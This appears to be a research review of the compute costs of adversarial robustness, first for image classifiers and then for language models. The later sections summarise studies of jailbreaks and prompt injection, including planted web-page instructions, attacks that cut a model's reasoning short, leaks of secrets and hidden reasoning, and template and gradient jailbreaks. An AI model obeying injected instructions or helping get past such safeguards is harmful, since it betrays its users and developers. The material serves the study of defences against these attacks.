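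On CIFAR-100, the transformer scores 82.45% on clean images and 44.07% under attack. It is a single network, yet it nearly matches the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS and has higher robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still 13.6 points below that of the best standard model. Wu, Song and colleagues don't report the same transformer's accuracy after standard training, so it is unknown how much accuracy this architecture loses when trained for robustness.

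They trained their transformers with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images. For a smaller transformer on CIFAR-10, they also varied the weight on robustness:

| Weight on robustness | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.2% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 71.1% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 70.7% | 93.1% |

Raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy by 2.1 points and didn't improve its robust accuracy. In earlier work, WideResNets had reached their highest robust accuracy at a weight of 5. Using that setting for this transformer instead of 2 would lower clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy.

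## The computation needed to train and run robust image classifiers

Robust networks have come closer to standard ones in clean accuracy, partly because developers now train larger networks on many more images. This improvement has required more computation, both to train the networks and to run them.

### Counting the passes

With a ten-step attack, each training update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a finer count, using the computation in one forward pass, which produces the network's answer, as the unit. An ordinary update takes three units, because its backward pass, which produces the gradients, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An attack step doesn't need gradients for the network's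 parameters, so its backward pass takes only about one unit, and ten steps take 20. TRADES adds seven units for processing the clean and attacked images. The total is 27 units, or nine times the computation of an ordinary update, slightly less than the first estimate of eleven times.

Measured training times agree fairly well with these counts. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that a WideResNet took 780 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack. The second time is 6.9 times the first, whereas the simple count gives eight times.

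### Cheaper attacks during training

Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses the backward pass that updates the network's parameters to compute the gradient for the image as well. This takes almost no extra computation, and each pass improves both the network and the attack. To give each image several attack steps, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and keeps the accumulated changes to the images. It also divides the number of passes through the dataset by m, so the total computation stays the same.

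| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step attack | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matches the robustness of training against the seven-step attack in about a seventh of the time. This removes nearly all the extra computation, but the model still loses accuracy on clean images.

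Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. They started the attack from a random point within the perturbation budget instead of from the clean image. Each update takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. They also sped up training with two general techniques, a learning rate that rises and then falls and lower-precision arithmetic. The next table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on one graphics processor (GPU), with a budget of 8/255 and a 50-step PGD test.

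| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Most of the time saved came from the general techniques and a different network. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original seven-step training code of Mądry and colleagues would take 4,966 minutes (more than three days). With the fast techniques, seven-step training took 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and single-step training took 6.3 minutes. Using a single step therefore cut the time less than threefold, and the full seven-step run in the table is still 4.6 points more robust than the single-step run.

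On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 30.2% with single-step training and 31.1% with free training, but free training's clean accuracy was five percentage points higher. AutoAttack gives lower figures than PGD here too. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, lists Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 43.21%, compared with 70.69% for a much larger 2023 network that was also trained on generated images.

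### How single-step training collapses

The two zeros in the last table are examples of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a CIFAR-10 run in which this happened around the 13th pass through the training images. A developer who monitored only the training attack would think the network had become more robust.

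Wong and colleagues suggest that the network learns to withstand only a narrow set of changes. A full step from the clean image moves nearly every colour value up or down by exactly ε, so the network is never trained on smaller changes. Random starting points add smaller changes, but too long a step pushes most values back to ±ε.

Stopping the training when PGD accuracy drops preserves some robustness. In the two failed runs, this gave robust accuracy of 38.9% and 40.4%, with clean accuracy of only 71%. GradAlign, another remedy, adds a loss term that keeps the gradients at nearby points similar, so that a single step still approximates the worst change well. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that such remedies can take as long as multi-step training, which removes the reason for using a single step. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024)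 describes other approaches, such as choosing the starting point from attacks in earlier passes or letting the single step go outside the budget.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could become if computation were not a constraint. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they produced all of these with image generators, using seven different settings. In nearly all runs, the network saw each image once. Every run used TRADES with a ten-step attack at 8/255.

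The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures the quality of generated images by comparing their statistics with those of real images. An FID of zero means that the statistics match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.54.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, their main version is

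$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. Only better images reduce the third. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations (single additions or multiplications). Bartoldson and colleagues also found that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is approximately 1.2575 − 0.7496L. The predictions below combine these formulas for generated images of perfect quality.

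| Parameters | Training images | Operations | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ | 77% |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 8 × 10²² | 83% |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 8 × 10²⁴ | 86% |
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 8 × 10²⁶ | 87% |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 8 × 10²⁸ | 88% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 90% |

Each row takes a hundred times as much computation as the one above it, and the gain shrinks from five or six points to about one. The same formulas give an upper limit of 84% with the best generator in the study instead of a perfect one.

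The formula predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it. It also led to better networks. The previous record holder, at 70.69%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and a network with less than a third as many parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount. The best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack after training on 500 million images (some of them repeats), which took more than 10²¹ operations.

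Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful GPUs of 2024. This extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of their largest run, so the exponent is only approximate. The fitted curve is also almost flat at that point, so a small error in the fit would change the required computation enormously. With the rounded constants above, the curve levels off at 89.8%, slightly below their estimate of 90.5% for people. A more flexible formula they fitted to all seven generator settings implies a limit of about 87%. The prediction that current methods will gain very little from each further increase in computation is much more reliable than the figure of 10³⁰.

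### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, which can read images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people also labelled the clean versions, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked ones.

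If people classified all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes on tiny, blurred pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues used a stricter test for whether an attacked image still fitted its label. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid.

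In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, a horse had come to look like another animal. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

A target of 100% robust accuracy therefore makes little sense under these rules, because a network could reach it only by giving images labels that people would reject. Excluding the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, which is still 17 points below the estimate of 96.5% for people.

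The deceptive images also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier could exist. The argument assumes that all possible images of different classes are well separated, but this is false for at least some images if a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of something else.

Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about. The attacks were also designed to fool one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may rise as networks improve.

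### Other evidence on scaling

An earlier, smaller study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), trained 320 CIFAR-10 models and found that the best robust accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01. At that rate, a hundred times as much computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only 62.8%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation. The training data included at most a million generated images, which may be why the gains were even smaller than the later formula predicts.

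The results on ImageNet are more encouraging. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an image transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. It used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best network, and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 59.6% to 71.0% and clean accuracy from 78.9% to 83.9%.

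Without shortcuts, the run would have taken about 20 times as much computation. For most of the training, the network trained on shrunken pictures and weak attacks of one or two steps. A short final stage used full-sized pictures and three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller transformer, using pictures of half the width and height in the main stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

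Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 formula, which also predicts clear gains at their level of computation, roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Both studies support increasing network and dataset size together. Replacing a large transformer with a bigger one that took three times the computation added only 0.2 points of accuracy under PGD with the standard ImageNet training set, but 2.2 points with a training set ten times as large.

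The CIFAR-10 formula describes only WideResNets, and a better architecture could shift the curve. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported an image transformer that reached 74.97%, 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. This modest gain doesn't suggest that extra computation will start to improve robustness more quickly. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which Bartoldson co-wrote, still describes robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved. It looks instead at extra inference compute, which in its experiments mainly helped models that adversarial training had already made robust.

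### Larger networks in use

An adversarially trained network needs no more computation per image than a standard one of the same size, but the most robust networks are large. Debenedetti and colleagues count 10.5 billion operations per CIFAR-10 image for a WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 billion for a WideResNet-70-16. The best 28-10 on RobustBench has 67.73% robust accuracy, and the 70-16 that held the record before Bartoldson and colleagues broke it has 70.69%. The larger network therefore uses over seven times the computation per image to gain about three percentage points of robust accuracy.

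A developer can reduce this computation by training a smaller network for longer. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a network of half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. Labelling an image takes about 1/27 as much computation as training on it, so the smaller network makes up for its extra training after labelling roughly five times as many images as the larger one trained on. If the larger network trained on 500 million images, the smaller one would have to label nearly 3 billion. A large online service might do that quickly, but a factory camera might never label that many.

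Increasing model size also improves general robustness, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used random noise, masked pictures, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R to test models trained in many different ways. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average error by about 13 percentage points. The paper calls these tests attacks, but most of them aren't aimed at a particular network's weaknesses, so the trend is weak evidence about resistance to PGD.

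### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing labels an image by a majority vote over noisy copies, and it is the clearest case of buying robustness with inference compute. In the general form of Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here p_A is the network's probability of giving the winning label to a noisy copy, p_B is its probability of giving the runner-up, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling. It first uses 100 copies to guess the winning label. It then classifies 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence, and assumes the worst case for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A.

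If σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the cautious estimate of p_A is 98.9%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57.

The method needs so many copies because a small sample can't show that errors are rare. If 100 copies all agree, p_A could still be as low as 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.38. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.95. A thousand times as much computation therefore increases the largest possible radius by a factor of only 2.5.

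Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one GPU to guarantee the label of a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting an ImageNet label without calculating a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and 65% of the predictions were correct. The method gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by pushing an image towards a tie.

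More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. For a radius of 1, the best ImageNet classifier had 57% clean accuracy and guaranteed correct predictions on 37% of test images. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. These radii are small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks, because ImageNet pictures have so many colour values. Shafahi and colleagues equate a radius of 3 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 2/255, half the usual budget.

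### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduces *DiffPure*, which uses such a model to clean an image before it is passed to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. The classifier needs no adversarial training, but the diffusion model has to be trained.

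The original method takes dozens of noise-removal steps, each a pass through a large network. The time per image rises in proportion to the amount of noise added. *ADBM* (2024) says the heavy computation at inference "greatly hinders its practical application", though it found that a faster sampler could use fewer steps without much loss of robustness. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) later compressed the process into a single step, and reports 0.1 seconds per ImageNet picture and 0.5 seconds for portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) first applies a smoothing filter that needs little computation and neutralises many attacked images in under a second.

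The early robustness figures for purification were too high. Attacking the whole system with PGD requires gradients through every removal step, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes those gradients unreliable, so early tests used approximations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD worked better than AutoAttack against these defences, although AutoAttack is usually stronger. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss at the intermediate steps to give the attack a useful signal throughout. It lowered robust accuracy by more than 20% on CIFAR-10 and more than 10% on ImageNet compared with earlier attacks.

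Under another attack designed for purification, the one-step method had a robust accuracy of 34.1% in front of one image transformer, compared with 16.6% for the original method. In front of a Swin-B, the one-step method had 53.9% and the original 45.1%. Purification still gives some protection to a classifier that has no other defence, but the amount varies greatly with the classifier, and a better attack could reduce it again, which is not true of a guarantee from randomised smoothing.

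The table below compares the methods. The robust accuracies come from different datasets, budgets and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Extra training | Extra inference | What is gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step adversarial training | 9 to 11 times the cost per update | None at the same network size | About 50% on CIFAR-10 with a small network |
| Free adversarial training | Almost none | None | 46% on CIFAR-10 |
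| Single-step adversarial training | About twice the cost per update | None | 46% on CIFAR-10, with a risk of collapse |
| Scaling up on CIFAR-10 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | More than 10²¹ operations in total | About 10 times that of a WideResNet-28-10 | 73.7% |
| Scaling up on ImageNet (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 12 times the previous best network's | A network with 5 times the parameters | 71.0%, and higher clean accuracy |
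| Randomised smoothing | Little, since the network trains on noisy images | 100 copies for a label, about 100,000 for a guarantee | Guaranteed labels for 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
| Diffusion purification | A diffusion model | Dozens of passes, or 0.1 seconds in one step | 34% to 54% in one-step tests with image transformers, without a guarantee |

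## Language models: reasoning time, model size and resistance to attack

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attacks on it can cause failures other than a wrong label. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give an answer that its developer has forbidden, such as help with a crime. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page, and the model follows them.

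It can be hard to judge whether an attack has succeeded. A slightly altered picture of a frog still shows a frog, but people may disagree about whether a general answer about privacy software helps a criminal. Some recorded successes may therefore reflect an unclear rule rather than a weak model.

General robustness in text means coping with typing errors, rewording, and unfamiliar subjects or styles. Its boundary with adversarial robustness is less settled for text than for images. One survey, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), puts noisy prompts under adversarial robustness. Another, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), lists resistance to attacks and performance on unfamiliar inputs as separate but overlapping abilities. The same typo tests general robustness if it occurs by accident, and adversarial robustness if an attacker tried many typos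 and kept the one that caused an error.

### Longer reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can lengthen this reasoning, and so use more inference compute, without retraining the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined whether longer reasoning makes attacks fail. They varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, using the same setting that improves the models' ordinary performance. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks or tell them anything about the attacks.

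Most of the tests had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. In another test, the model had to answer a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.

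One attack filled the marked block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. For any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, though longer attacks took more reasoning to resist. A second attack used another language model, which revised its attempts up to 25 times based on why earlier ones had failed. More reasoning also reduced this attack's success rate on the mathematical tasks, and on the web pages the rate reached zero in most settings.

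A low attack success rate didn't always mean that a model was resisting the attack. When the attacker's goal was to make the model multiply the answer by 7, the attack failed against models that did almost no reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and failed again when reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues believe the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning because the models did too little computation to carry out the attacker's instruction.

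Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand without knowing which of five effort levels they faced. They searched until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, then tried every prompt on the other four levels.

| Effort level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

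On average, human attackers needed about twice as many attempts to succeed at the highest level as at the lowest. But each average comes from only 20 successes, so if every attempt at a level had the same chance of working, the standard error would be more than a fifth of the average. The three middle levels are therefore indistinguishable. None of the levels came close to stopping the attackers.

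More reasoning also failed to help when the rule was vague. The attacking model was given a harmful request and told to obtain related information using any wording. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. It usually began by removing the harmful intent from the request, so a helpful answer might not have broken OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between those rules and the automatic grader. On a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, however, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning.

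Attackers can also target the reasoning process. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more open to attack, while o1-preview was much less affected. A developer can detect this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. In some of these cases, the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, though difficult cases may also have caused both the long reasoning and the errors.

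Unlike adversarial training on images, extra reasoning doesn't usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and in these models it improves accuracy. It requires more computation on each request, which a developer can limit by reserving high effort for risky tasks.

Not every model benefits from more reasoning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), in which reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust and longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that more reasoning effort protected recent OpenAI models from one attack but left another model vulnerable at every setting.

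### When attackers can reach the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues judged attacks by the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when attackers can also see or exploit the intermediate reasoning steps. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they inserted a marker that ended the reasoning and prompted a final answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

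Wu, Xiang and colleagues first repeated the earlier kind of test, counting only final answers. Longer reasoning helped most of the models resist prompt injection and attempts to extract a secret from their instructions. For example, QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of injections with 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to extraction rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions, and the researchers think that longer reasoning helped the models apply this rule. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every reasoning length tested.

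The results reversed when Wu, Xiang and colleagues searched the reasoning itself for secrets, unsafe content or signs of the injected instruction. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and its resistance to extraction fell by roughly 60%. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

Some decline is almost inevitable with this measure. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, the probability that a chain of L tokens reveals something satisfies

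$$P(\text{forbidden content appears}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L.$$

When p is one in 10,000, this minimum is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Adding tokens to a chain can't remove forbidden content that has already appeared, so the useful finding is how large the decline is in real models.

The harm from visible reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. A secret in the reasoning has leaked even if the final answer withholds it, and the reasoning can contain dangerous instructions even if the model ends by refusing. But if a planted instruction appears in the reasoning while the model is writing a summary, it does no damage as long as the summary is correct.

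Hiding the reasoning prevents only some of these failures. If a model can use tools while it reasons, an injected instruction may trigger a harmful action before there is any final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues simulated this by telling models they could call outside programs while reasoning. Phi-4-reason avoided every unsafe call with a budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the experiment shows how the failure can happen but doesn't measure the risk in deployed agents. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a separate competition, people extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

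The two studies are compatible. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply a clear rule to its final answer, but it also gives an attacker more material or more actions to exploit before that answer. Neither study shows whether other uses of inference compute, such as voting among several separate answers, have the same weakness.

### Why some models gain more from extra computation

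Extra reasoning helped o1 much less with attacked images than with text. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images altered to fool other models, the highest reasoning effort reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues explain this with their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra inference compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can't apply a rule such as "ignore small alterations" if the alteration has destroyed its internal representation of the picture. Adversarial training makes altered pictures more familiar, so the model has something usable to reason about.

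When McDonald and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only descriptions of attacked images from a standard vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), more reasoning didn't improve its labels. In one example, the vision-language model described an attacked photograph of a water bird as a person swimming.

They first tested the hypothesis on three related models by attacking an image with PGD until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. To add inference compute, they lengthened the prompt by repeating a correct description of the object, which the model was meant to trust over the image. The table gives the average number of PGD steps needed for the attack to succeed at a budget of 64/255.

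| Model | Adversarial training | No added description | Five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, image encoder only | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

With the longer prompt, the attacker had to do about 2.5 times as much work against the most robust model, but only 1.2 times as much against the standard one. At the smaller budget of 16/255, the lightly trained model gained more, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because a smaller budget keeps the picture closer to the training data.

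A second experiment on Attack-Bard compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. It included two much larger standard models to check whether size could explain the difference.

| Model | Clean accuracy, direct → with reasoning | Accuracy under attack, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
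| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

The large models had to choose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Under attack, only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly at the 1% level, but the gains for LLaVA and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen would be significant at the more common 5% level. The table therefore shows that size alone doesn't produce the benefit, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for standard models.

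Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy here too. When all three models answer directly, the two adversarially trained ones are 7 to 8 points less accurate than LLaVA on clean images. With reasoning, they are more accurate than LLaVA answering directly, but about 10 points less accurate than LLaVA with reasoning.

An experiment by McDonald and colleagues most clearly separates the effect of robustness from that of model size. They tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss, which has 20 billion parameters, with both its original image encoder and an adversarially trained version. The encoder converts a picture into a form the language model can use. The model's size and method of reasoning stayed the same. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens substantially improved accuracy on attacked images only with the adversarially trained encoder.

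The most robust models may not gain the most from more reasoning. When McDonald and colleagues trained the encoder with a smaller budget of 4/255, the model started out more accurate under attack but gained little from more reasoning, and its clean accuracy was lower. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the improvement that reasoning could provide. These experiments all used altered images, so they don't establish that the hypothesis holds for jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

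### Model size and adversarial training

A larger model also uses more computation for every token. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured whether this makes it harder to attack. The study used the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most tests were classification tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam, because even tiny models can do these well. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. The study counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a failure couldn't come from a lack of ability.

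Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when models compared the lengths of two words. Robustness did rise steadily with size when Howe and colleagues tested whether safety-trained Qwen2.5 models would refuse harmful requests.

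Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Accuracy on clean validation data usually stayed the same or improved, unlike that of most image classifiers, possibly because these tasks are much simpler than labelling photographs. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation in total because each round took much more.

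Robustness to one attack carried over only partly to others. Training against a strong gradient-based attack also protected models from a weaker attack that needs no gradients. When the attacker moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model.

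To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted attack computation against training computation on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much. An attacker who also doubles their computation therefore succeeds more often than before.

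This result concerns growth rates, not total computation. The developer trains the model once, whereas the attacker in these tests has to spend computation on every input. The lines for larger models also lay further towards the defender's side of the graph. If that shift continued, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model would take more computation than defending it. This prediction goes beyond the models tested and assumes that attackers don't find a more efficient method.

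### What an attack on a larger model costs

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured attacks on conversational models by the number of arithmetic operations they require, because one step of one attack may take many times as much computation as one step of another. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 kinds of harmful request and allowed each attack up to ten steps. The gradient-based attack optimises a string of tokens, trying 128 candidates at each step. The template attack inserts the request into ready-made prompts that disguise it, which takes very little computation. The figures below are in trillions of operations per request, up to the point where half of the requests have succeeded.

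| Parameters | Gradient attack, cost | Gradient attack, success | Template attack, cost | Template attack, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

Breaking the largest model took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest with the gradient attack, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Across model sizes, the final success rate fell by 5 points with templates and by 26 with the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe the final rates as similar across sizes, which is accurate only for templates.

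The attack takes more computation partly because the larger model takes more computation to run. Each candidate in the gradient attack requires a pass through the target, and a pass through a model about 15 times as large takes about 15 times the computation, so the attack would need more computation even if the larger model were no more resistant. The success rates after ten steps don't depend on the computation per pass, and they show a real but modest gain in resistance to the gradient attack and almost none to templates. Since an attacker can choose the method that takes less computation, size alone offers little protection.

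Training mattered more than size in these tests, and more training wasn't always better. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, after each stage of training. Template attacks succeeded every time against the base model and 50% of the time after it had learned from example answers. The success rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

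Safety training can also reduce one weakness while increasing another, as adversarial training on images does. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 98% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 75% of the time against a version with extra safety training, but the success rate of the gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, which differ greatly from the odd strings the gradient attack produces.

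In other comparisons, too, size and general ability had a small or inconsistent effect on resistance to attack. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (rank correlation −0.64), but with only seven models this could be due to chance (p = 0.12). *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that usefulness and risk from prompt injection both rose sharply between small and medium-sized Qwen agents, but the risk didn't change steadily with size. A very weak agent may be safe only because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions, as with o1 at its lowest effort.

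*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that models that scored higher on a general knowledge test refused openly harmful requests more often, but also complied more often with some requests that disguised the harm.

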